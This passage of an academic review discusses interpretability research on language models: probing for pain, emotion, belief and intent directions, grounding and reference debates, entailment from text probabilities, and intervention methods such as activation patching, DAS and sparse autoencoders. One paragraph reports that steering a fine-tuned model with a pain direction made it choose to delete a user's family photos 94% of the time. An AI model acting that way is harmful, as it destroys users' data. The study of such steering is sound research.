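Researchers have used similar methods to look for inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Their control sentences described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. In 25 open models, they subtracted the average hidden state for the control sentences from the average for the pain sentences, after removing the main directions in which the controls vary.

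They measured how well this direction works by its AUC, the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control. The AUC was 0.91 to 1.00 on sentences they hadn't used to build the direction. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 with averaged static vectors, compared with 0.73 for the best keyword classifier. The static direction was much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (AUC 0.66 to 0.71), whereas the language models separated the two in every case.

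In a reply, Tagliabue and colleagues accept that static vectors can separate the sentences, but show that these vectors lack the pain direction's ability to distinguish mistreatment of the model from a user's suffering. They wrote conversations in which a user insults or manipulates the model, and others in which the user describes their own suffering. In the language models, the first kind scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the second. With four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Rewriting insults so that users aimed them at themselves also lowered the score in most models, although most of the words stayed the same.

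This is an advantage over averaged word vectors. But a model of word statistics that kept word order might also do better than an average, so Tagliabue and colleagues go too far when they conclude that statistical correlations between words can't explain the advantage.

It is also unclear whose pain the direction represents. The difference was almost the same (0.98) when the assistant spoke every line and the user was about to reply, and it was 1.27 when the model played a talking teapot. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next.

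Tagliabue and colleagues also added the direction to the hidden states of a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B. When the model had to delete either a user's family photos and poems or their spam folder, it chose to delete the photos and poems 94% of the time, compared with 19% for random directions and 0% without any change. But it pressed a free button for pain relief less often than the unchanged model (56% against 86%), whereas one would expect pain to make it press the button more often. The direction clearly affects behaviour, and no comparison with static vectors can explain that away, but its effects don't match its label very well.

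Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues similarly reported in 2026 that directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify the emotion of a character in a story, even though the writer was told never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. That rule still allows words that usually accompany the emotion. In their example for *desperate*, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest.

Because the original stories were not available, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same rule. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Using only the static vector for each emotion's name, with no training stories, identified the right emotion 28% to 33% of the time. In a separate test on human-written Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word lowered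 the average AUC by only about 0.01.

These results show that avoiding a word is a poor control for vocabulary. Barenholtz tested neither Claude nor the original stories, so the results don't establish that Claude represents emotions only through vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same, and averaged word vectors can't be used to test those.

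### Whether form alone can give meaning

A perfect map of France inside a model would not by itself make the model's word *Lyon* refer to the city. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone cannot teach a model meaning. The argument has three premises:

- A model trained only on text receives only form, which means strings of symbols.
- Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, such as objects or what speakers intend to communicate.
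- Nobody can learn that relation from form alone.

A thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), makes the last premise plausible. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

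The decoding results disprove only a strong version of this last premise, that text contains no recoverable information about how things outside language are arranged. Even averages of static vectors can be used to make rough predictions of latitude. But in every experiment, the researchers supplied the link between the vectors and the actual places, either as coordinates for training or as a few reference points. Someone might likewise learn from the Chinese dictionary that two symbols stand for neighbouring cities without learning which cities they are.

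Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the premise that meaning has to be a relation to things outside language. They think much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it connects to other concepts. *Unicorn*, for example, has a meaning although there are no unicorns. Decoding results matter most for this reply, because an organised map is a set of such connections. But they are incomplete evidence, because a conceptual role also includes how a concept affects inferences, which a probe doesn't test.

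Conceptual role also does not determine what a word refers to, as Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example shows. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets connect *water* with the same things, such as rain and thirst. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Two models trained on indistinguishable texts from the two planets would have the same vectors, so no probe could show which liquid their word *water* refers to.

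*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses such cases to challenge the premise that models receive only form. The paper considers only reference, which is narrower than meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. In its example, Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano because its history in his community leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not refer to anyone.

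The texts that train a model have histories of this kind too. If the model belongs to the linguistic community, its *Peano* refers to Peano, even if the model can say little about him. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does belong. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that to borrow a word's reference, a speaker must intend to use the word as others do, a condition it takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that children meet this condition without thinking about reference, so a very undemanding, implicit intention must be enough. It is unsettled whether a language model can have even that kind of intention.

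Decoding accuracy is irrelevant to this debate. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, a model that places Lyon in Norway still refers to Lyon, just as Luke refers to Peano. Their critics' view implies that a model without intentions does not refer to Lyon, even if the city's exact coordinates can be decoded from it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the model's internal states as well as its words. They distinguish several things people call grounding, including links between representations and links to the senses, and argue that the grounding problem is about how a representation connects to what it represents. Their final account, which they summarise on the Brains Blog, sets two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying this information helped the system succeed. Cojocariu (2026),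 in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the connection to the world is the relevant kind of grounding, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Probes give direct evidence that the first of these conditions is met, but it is easy to meet. GloVe's vectors carry information about latitude, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. The argument therefore depends mostly on the condition about selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can satisfy it when it rewards accurate answers, since accuracy depends on how the world is. For example, if training rewards a model for correctly identifying which of two cities is further north, states that carry information about latitude would persist because they carry it. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about training on text prediction alone, and their main example is a model that learns to track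 the board while predicting moves in a game.

A probe can't show why training produced a representation. Latitude might be decodable because it helped the model predict text, or only because it correlates with vocabulary that helped. Researchers could compare a model before and after fine-tuning on geography questions, then change the latitude encoded in its hidden states and see whether its answers change. If they didn't, it would be hard to argue that training had selected those states because they encode latitude.

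## Pragmatic information

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey research on several kinds of pragmatic information, including these four:

- An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. If Ann asks, "Do you sell paste?" and Bill replies, "I sell rubber cement", he implies that he doesn't sell paste.
- A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. *Theo stopped smoking* presupposes that Theo used to smoke.
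- A speech act is an action that someone performs by speaking, such as promising or requesting. "Can you open the window?" is usually a request.
- A discourse relation connects sentences or longer passages. In *The road is closed. A tree fell on it*, the second sentence explains the first.

Bill's implicature depends on his wanting to help Ann and knowing what is in his shop. If he said the same words, "I sell rubber cement", to a tax inspector, he would imply nothing about paste. A table of co-occurrences records neither Bill's goal nor who is listening. Writers often leave such things out because the people involved already know them.

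Some pragmatic information is easier to learn from text because particular words signal it. *Stopped* and *again* regularly introduce presuppositions, and *because* marks an explanation. Sentences like *Can you reach the salt?* are harder because their purpose changes with the situation.

### Entailment from the habits of speakers

Speakers' goals also affect which sentences they put next to each other. After "I have two cats", few people would add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which is redundant. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, used this habit to argue that text probabilities reveal entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. Entailment is a semantic relation, but their argument depends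 on pragmatic premises:

- Speakers prefer sentences that tell the listener more about what they believe, and avoid costly ones, such as long sentences.
- Listeners absorb everything they hear, so a sentence adds no information if the earlier ones already imply it.
- The language model has learned the probabilities of texts perfectly.

Let w be what the speaker believes about the world, I(y | x; w) the information that y adds after x, and c(y) the cost of saying y. The probability that the speaker continues with y is then

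p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where α sets how much information matters relative to cost. The speaker can also end the text, which adds no information and has a cost of c(end). The odds of saying y rather than stopping are therefore exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y) + c(end)).

If x entails y, the information term is zero whatever the speaker believes, and the odds depend only on the two costs. The same is true of someone who has just said y and might repeat it. Entailment therefore implies

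p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Every quantity in this equation is a probability of text, so nobody needs to know what the sentences mean to check it.

The original theorem also included the converse, that the equation holds only for entailment. According to an erratum, the equation can also hold for sentences that nearly contradict each other. Suppose y is false in 99% of the situations compatible with x, but so informative in the remaining 1% that speakers are 100 times as likely to say it as a redundant sentence of the same cost. On average, the two sentences are then equally likely.

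Applying the formula by counting sentences in a corpus is impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing pairs of four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, and testing pairs of ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷, which is ten million times GPT-3's training data. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that existing models would do so accurately enough. One reason was that people rarely say the same sentence twice, so training does little to make a model's estimate of p(y, y) accurate. They tested the formula only on an artificial language with seven utterances, where it distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance.

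### The prediction reversed

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the formula to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B, and to four large collections of sentence pairs with entailment labels. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives a score:

E(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

The theory predicts a score near 0 for entailment and a higher score for a sentence that adds something new. The score separated the two groups better than chance, but the scores were higher for entailment. The reversal remained when the researchers left out contradictions. Models that were better at predicting text also separated the groups better.

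The original direction worked better for sentences with *and* and *or*. For example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia".

The researchers then measured how often people write redundant sentences. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news and other sources, and looked for cases where the sixth followed logically from the first five. In one case, a restaurant reviewer criticised the oysters at length and then added "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." Redundant sentences ended 0.24% of runs from Wikipedia and 1.88% of runs from one news collection. The researchers estimated that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such a sentence less than 0.01% of the time. Of the redundant sentences, 44% repeated an earlier point and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

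The 2022 premises therefore needed revising. One possibility is that speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, giving the model several copies of x before y should restore the predicted direction, but it didn't. The other possibility is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process. Writing c(y | x) for the cost of y after x, and Δ(x, y) for the saving c(y) − c(y | x), the score becomes

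(original score) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

If sentences that entail a conclusion also make it much easier to process, the score can rise with entailment. But nobody has independently measured how much easier, and with suitable values the formula could fit either a rise or a fall. It also doesn't yet predict which constructions should follow the original rule.

Shared vocabulary is a simpler explanation. An entailed sentence is often about the same things as the sentence before it, which makes it more likely to come next, and the study's baseline controlled only for length. The passive sentences are a better test, because "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" both repeat a name from "Olivia saw Mia", but only the first is entailed. The reversed score worked here too, but the correct sentence always repeats the more recent name, which alone could make it more probable.

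So models' probabilities do carry information about entailment, but the 2022 derivation doesn't explain how it gets there.

### What models answer

These tests use the model's output probabilities, and most other evidence about pragmatics also comes from outputs. The survey by Ma and colleagues includes tests in which models choose an interpretation, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or play communication games.

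*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests implicature by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation. For example, a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The right answer is "Please close the window", and the four wrong answers are things the question could imply in other situations. On 400 difficult items, twelve models, all since replaced by newer ones, scored between 45% and 67%, while human annotators averaged 88%. The gap overstates the models' weakness, because the researchers chose these items partly for low agreement between models and annotators. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

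Models often overinterpret details. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but some models chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, tested how language models handle presupposition, using sentences like *If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife*. Several formal theories predict that this sentence presupposes only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets, but people usually conclude that he has a wife whether or not he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem. The researchers built about 8,500 sentence pairs and tested four small models, the largest with about a billion weights.

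Without further training on such sentences, RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched human judgments on all 900 original pairs. But the presupposition followed in every pair, so a model that always gave that answer would also score 100%. *If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit* presupposes that Matt has a wetsuit, but the sentence loses this presupposition if its second half is changed to *John's friend will bring her wetsuit*. On pairs altered in this way, the models were right only 24% to 52% of the time. Their perfect scores on the original pairs are therefore poor evidence that they could identify what a sentence presupposes.

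Large models do better in the game in *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites, and the other guesses the number. On a scale from *hot* (0) to *cold* (100), for instance, people's average guess for "early winter" was 76. The best models from each family guessed almost as accurately as people, and their guesses correlated with people's average guesses at above 0.9. However, each clue comes with an explicit goal and scale, whereas in conversation a listener often has to infer the goal.

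### Beliefs of characters in a story

A model may answer wrongly even when its hidden states contain the relevant information, and a correct answer doesn't reveal how that information is represented. There is much less evidence from inside models than from their answers. Two studies probe for representations of mental states that matter in conversation, but neither tests discourse relations or scalar inference, the step from *some* to *not all*.

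In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which someone may miss an important event. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the two versions. Each version ends with a statement about which milk the pitcher contains. The researchers trained linear probes on the output of every attention head in Mistral 7B at the last token. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it.

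Probes on many attention heads predicted whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but they were right more than 80% of the time on a group of heads in the middle layers.

The study compared its probes with chance, not with a classifier that sees only the words. Its design does rule out the simplest cue, whether Noor saw the swap, because she believes a statement that mentions almond milk if she saw it and one that mentions oat milk if she missed it. The probes could still have detected a narrow rule that a character who "does not see" a change is paired with the earlier state of affairs. Noor is also a character described in the text, whereas a listener usually has to work out the beliefs of the person speaking.

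Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the combination "Noor believes it, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while random directions had no effect. DeepSeek 7B's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, and the share of stories for which it got both right hardly changed (37% to 38%). The intervention seems to have biased DeepSeek towards one kind of answer without making it better at tracking beliefs.

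### What the sender wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, comes closer to testing speech acts. Someone shares something they made and wants the model either to acknowledge it or to criticise it. They first say either "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one" or "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." The final message is identical in both cases: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

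There were 60 objects and eight ways of phrasing each wish. Kwon trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the model's reply, using seven phrasings, and tested them on the eighth. A classifier that used only word counts had the same training and test sets. Kwon then repeated the experiment with other contexts:

| Context before the message | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge or criticise, wish stated | 48% | 100% |
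| The same, with an explicit request in both cases | 69% | 90–100% |
| Acknowledge or criticise, wish only implied | 65% | 87–95% |
| Listen to a problem or solve it, wish only implied | 57% | 71–86% |

Implied wishes were conveyed through circumstances, such as whether the object was a birthday present or part of a portfolio. A present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, so Kwon trained probes on warm contexts and tested them on neutral ones. The probes were right 63% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen2.5 3B. Warmth therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but the remaining evidence in Llama is modest.

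For stated wishes, the probe reached 99% in versions of two models that had only been trained to predict text, so later training to follow instructions did not create the distinction. The models' replies did not always reflect it. Qwen2.5 3B offered unwanted feedback in about a third of its replies to people who only wanted acknowledgement, although the probe correctly identified what they wanted every time. Testing only the model's output would have underestimated the information in its hidden states.

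It is less clear that the probes detect intent. The final message is identical, but attention can carry information about the earlier words into the hidden state, so the state may only reflect that the context contained words like *flaws*. Word counts are a weak check on this because they treat *flaws* and *mistakes* as unrelated. Averaged static vectors would capture the similarity, and Barenholtz found that they can be used to identify emotions in stories that never name those emotions, but Kwon did not report that baseline. The 120 messages also contain only eight independent wordings of each wish, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than the number of messages suggests.

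### Same words, different situation

A stricter experiment would use the same words for the whole context as well as the message. Word order alone can then change the situation:

- The guest is by the open window and the host is by the heater. The guest asks, "Don't you feel cold?"
- The host is by the open window and the guest is by the heater. The guest asks, "Don't you feel cold?"

In the first version, the guest is probably hinting that the host should close the window. In the second, the guest is probably concerned about the host. Both versions have the same word counts and the same averaged static vectors, so neither representation can distinguish them.

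A probe could still succeed by using only who is by the window. Adding versions in which the host asks the question would prevent this. The intent would then depend on whether the speaker is the one in the cold, so neither the speaker's identity nor the seating would predict it alone. Varying the order of the two clauses would stop the probe from relying on who is mentioned first. Human readers should judge every item, and the researchers should keep only the items on which most readers agree.

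The probe might still detect that the speaker is cold rather than that the speaker wants something. To tell which, researchers could train it on the window scenes and test it on others, such as two people on a crowded bench. "Do you have enough room?" is a hint from someone squeezed into a corner and an offer from someone with space to spare. If the probe also distinguished hints from offers in the bench scenes, and did better than a probe on an untrained network, its success would be hard to explain by vocabulary or the details of one scene.

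## Whether models use the information that probes find

In the first section's toy model, a probe could read a noun's grammatical number from either of two values, but only one of them affected the verb. An intervention, which changes a hidden state while the model is running, can show which one does. A model uses a property for a task if changing the encoded property changes the output in the expected way and changes little else. The second condition matters because almost any large disturbance would change the verb, and one that also changed the topic would be poor evidence that the model uses grammatical number to choose the verb.

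### Changing the number of a subject

The opening *The prints of every vase* should continue with *aggravate* rather than *aggravates*. Suppose that a model's hidden state h at *vase* consists of two numbers. The subject's number lies along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), with plural subjects at +1 and singular ones at −1. The topic lies along the perpendicular direction v = (0.8, −0.6), with art at +2 and football at −2. The state is therefore u + 2v, or (2.2, −0.4). If the log odds of *aggravate* against *aggravates* are 4(u · h), *aggravate* has a probability of 98%. Here is what different interventions do to this state:

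| Intervention | Number | Topic | State | Probability of *aggravate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +2 | (2.2, −0.4) | 98% |
| Erase number | 0 | +2 | (1.6, −1.2) | 50% |
| Copy the whole state from *The goal of every striker* | −1 | −2 | (−2.2, 0.4) | 2% |
| Copy only the number from that state | −1 | +2 | (1.0, −2.0) | 2% |

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing a property from a model's hidden states and measuring how the model's predictions change. One way to erase grammatical number is to train a linear probe for it, subtract the part of every hidden state that lies along the probe's direction, and repeat both steps until no new probe does better than guessing. They found that an ordinary probe's accuracy for a property in BERT did not correlate with the property's importance for predicting words.

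LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases a property in a single step. Let δ be the difference between the average plural state and the average singular state, μ the average of all states and Σ their covariance matrix. The edited state is

h′ = h − δ × (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Plural and singular subjects then have the same average state, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. LEACE does this while changing the states as little as possible on average, but it leaves nonlinear information in place. In the earlier example where a noun is plural exactly when two numbers have the same sign, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing.

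Erasure also leaves the model with no value for number, which doesn't happen in normal use. Activation patching avoids this by copying a hidden state from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on *The print of every vase*, saves the state at *vase* after some layer, and inserts it at the same word and layer when the model processes *The prints of every vase*. The effect of the patch is the change in the probability of *aggravates*. Repeating this at other words and layers shows where the information about number is at each stage. Because the two openings differ only in the subject's number, the patch shouldn't change the topic. Patching from *The goal of every striker* would change the topic as well as the number. Patching doesn't show which part of the state matters, even with well-matched sentences. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities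 in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a result should hold for different words and sentence patterns before anyone treats it as a general mechanism.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the state to copy. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, here "find the number of the subject, then choose the matching verb". The method looks for a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and replaces only the part of the state that lies along them:

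h′ = h + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh)

h_source is the state from the other sentence. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts R until the model's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. In the example, R should converge to u. Copying the grammatical number from *The goal of every striker* then gives h − 2u, or (1.0, −2.0), which is the state for a singular subject in a sentence about art. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new examples that produce the predicted output.

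A successful swap can still be misleading because it may activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues have warned. Suppose one number in the state is +1 for plural and −1 for singular but has no effect on the output, while a second number affects the verb but is always 0 in normal use. Swapping in the singular value along the diagonal between them turns the plural state (1, 0) into (0, −1). The verb changes only because the second number is no longer 0.

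### Agreement and unfinished sentences

In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues used erasure to study subject-verb agreement and reported that BERT relies on a linear encoding of grammatical number to choose the verb form. The evidence that models use whole parse trees is weaker.

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, tried to change how GPT-2 parses an unfinished sentence. In *Even though the band left the party*, the party may be what the band left, in which case a new clause such as *I stayed* should follow. Or *the party* may be the subject of the next clause, which could continue with *went on*. The researchers trained probes to predict the steps of a parser, then repeatedly moved the hidden states a small distance in the direction that made one parse more probable according to the probe:

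h ← h + ε ∇P(parse | h)

They tried this with three probes, and only one shifted GPT-2's continuations as expected. That probe was a small neural network applied to the states of the two words that the parser might link next. One of the other two was based on the structural probe's distances.

The largest effect was in the second layer of the smallest GPT-2. Eisape and colleagues describe it as a rise of about 8-fold, or 3 nats, in the probability of continuations like *went on*. These figures don't agree, since 3 nats is a factor of about 20 and 3 bits is a factor of 8. They also call their effects small in absolute terms. The edits didn't have the predicted effects on continuations that fit both parses, such as *that was raging*, or neither, such as a full stop. The results are some evidence that a representation of the parse affects the output, but they don't show that the edits changed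 little else. Structural-probe scores also fail to predict which models have better grammar, so it remains uncertain whether models use complete trees.

### From dogs to corgis

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) tested four models with questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" *Daxable* is an invented word, so models can't recall the answer. The correct answer is yes whenever the second category belongs to the first. A model that relied on similarity might wrongly answer no for birds and penguins, and yes for birds and bees.

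The researchers used DAS to find a subspace for the step "corgis are a kind of dog". As a control, they retrained it with *chart* and *view* as the required answers instead of *yes* and *no*. The swaps then worked less well, which is evidence that DAS had not simply learned an arbitrary link between states and answers. They also tested the original subspace only on hard pairs, where the member is unlike its category or the non-member resembles it. These are the results when similarity comes from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects:

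| Model | Correct answers | Successful swaps, all kinds of pairs | Successful swaps, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle category membership with similarity. The drop on hard pairs was smaller (3 to 5 points) when they measured similarity with word-sense vectors.

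The swaps succeeded about as often as the models answered correctly. The subspace may therefore encode the model's answer for each pair, including its mistakes, rather than separately encoding which category includes which. Either way, the models use information that correlates with category membership but isn't identical to it. This is consistent with the difficulty of separating inclusion from similarity in co-occurrence data, although the experiment doesn't test why the models mix the two.

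### Capitals by addition

In word2vec, adding one fixed vector to a country's vector gives roughly its capital's vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a similar addition inside GPT-2 Medium. They applied the model's output step after each layer to see which word the hidden state favoured. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the top word was *Poland* after layer 18 and *Warsaw* after layer 19. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, caused this change by adding a vector to the hidden state.

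They replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with this vector while the model processed nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The text did not mention capitals, and the vector came from a question about Poland, but *Beijing* became the top prediction. Across all countries and territories, the correct capital's average rank rose from about tenth to third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. Similar vectors put the capitalised form of a word first in 53.5% of cases and the past tense of a verb first in 7.8%.

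In about 37% of cases, the capital vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, not for those where several words share an answer. Static word vectors have the same weakness, as the analogies between cities and states showed. The experiment shows that a fixed step can carry out part of a relation in a new context, but the success rates are low enough that other mechanisms may also be involved.

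### Six months after August

Co-occurrence statistics can explain why the months form a circle in a model's hidden states. The circle alone does not show that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round it.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether the circle of months affects the model's answer. They gave models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is" and took the five directions in which the hidden states at the month's name vary most. Within those directions, they fitted a linear map that placed month m at (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)). They then moved the state to another month's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts.

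In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other month. When the researchers placed a weekday's state at points inside and outside its circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. A model can have the circle without being able to use it for this task. GPT-2 also arranges the months in a circle, but it answered only 10 of the 144 questions about months correctly, while Llama answered 143 correctly.

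Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, followed the calculation further in Llama 3.1 8B. Using DAS at the last token of the question, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy, up to the feed-forward network of layer 18. Just after that network, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swapping the answer worked almost every time, so the network is evidently where the model combines the two inputs. But the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

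Patching between tasks showed that the model computes an ordinary sum at layer 18, even for questions about months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered *February*, the month that corresponds to 14. These patches worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with extra hundreds, patches in this direction produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The model also distinguishes 9 from 21 at this layer, although both correspond to September. Even when the model answered a question like "twenty months after October" incorrectly, patching from that question into an addition problem often produced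 the right sum, in this case 30.

Llama first adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 into *February*. It represents the sum n as an angle, 2πn/T, on each of several circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 12. For example, 4 and 14 have the same position on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but are half a turn apart on the circle with a period of 20.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of this addition to 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward network. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that network left it at 86%. The researchers could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours using probes trained only on plain addition. But they had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, which suggests that other parts of the state also influence the answer.

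The two studies are compatible. The experiment by Engels and colleagues shows that the circle at the word *August* can supply later layers with the month. Twelve arbitrary labels could do the same, so the intervention's success doesn't imply that the model calculates by rotating the circle. It also doesn't show that the circle is the only source of this information in an ordinary run, because the researchers had removed the alternatives. Feucht and colleagues identify the calculation itself, but only for one model and for questions that count forwards. How the model converts 14 into *February* is still unknown.

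### What sparse autoencoders add

DAS needs a hypothesis about which property to look for. Sparse autoencoders can suggest properties that nobody thought of, because they learn from unlabelled hidden states. For a hidden state h, an autoencoder calculates

z = ReLU(Eh)

and reconstructs h as Dz. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (a penalty on activity in z)

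The columns of D are the features, and z holds their strengths. There are usually many more features than dimensions in the hidden state, but the penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given token. The features can separate properties that share a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of a neuron that is active for both plural nouns and comments in Python code.

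Researchers have also traced how such features affect one another. In one kind of circuit, for instance, a feature for plural subjects makes a plural verb more likely. To establish this, researchers have to change the feature's strength and see whether the verb changes, as they would for a direction found by a probe, because the feature's label alone isn't enough evidence.

Labels are especially weak evidence because autoencoders also find plausible features in untrained networks. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that features from transformers with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones on automatic tests of interpretability. A likely reason is that random layers preserve much of the information about which words are in the text, so an autoencoder can still find features for particular words. An untrained network is as important a control for autoencoders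 as it is for probes.

Curved concepts cause another problem. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but both would be active for most points on it. The penalty is lower if each region, such as a weekday, has its own feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that all of them split curved concepts across many partly redundant features. When the concept was calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features for the last digit, each active for every tenth year, and others for the decade.

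Normal hidden states for weekdays lie on a curve that no single feature contains, so adding one weekday feature to a hidden state may push it off the curve. Moving along the curve, from the average state for *Wednesday* to the average for *Thursday*, shifted the output probabilities smoothly.

Working out which features belong together is also difficult. Engels and colleagues had found circles by grouping features that point in similar directions. In tests on colours, weekdays and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity of direction didn't identify the right groups. Statistics about which features are active together, or exclude one another, worked much better.

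### Any algorithm in any network

DAS assumes that a property occupies a flat subspace, which can contain a circle but not every possible encoding. More flexible maps could capture other encodings, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such tests become meaningless if the map is unrestricted.

In the general version, a reversible function φ turns the hidden state into a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps some of them between two sentences, then applies φ in reverse to get a new hidden state. If φ is flexible enough, it can identify the input words from the hidden state, compute that the subject is plural, and store this as a separate value. After the swap, applying φ in reverse can return any hidden state that happens to make the model produce *aggravates*. The intervention then works perfectly because φ did the grammatical analysis.

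The theorem states that any algorithm can be aligned with any network in this way, under five assumptions:
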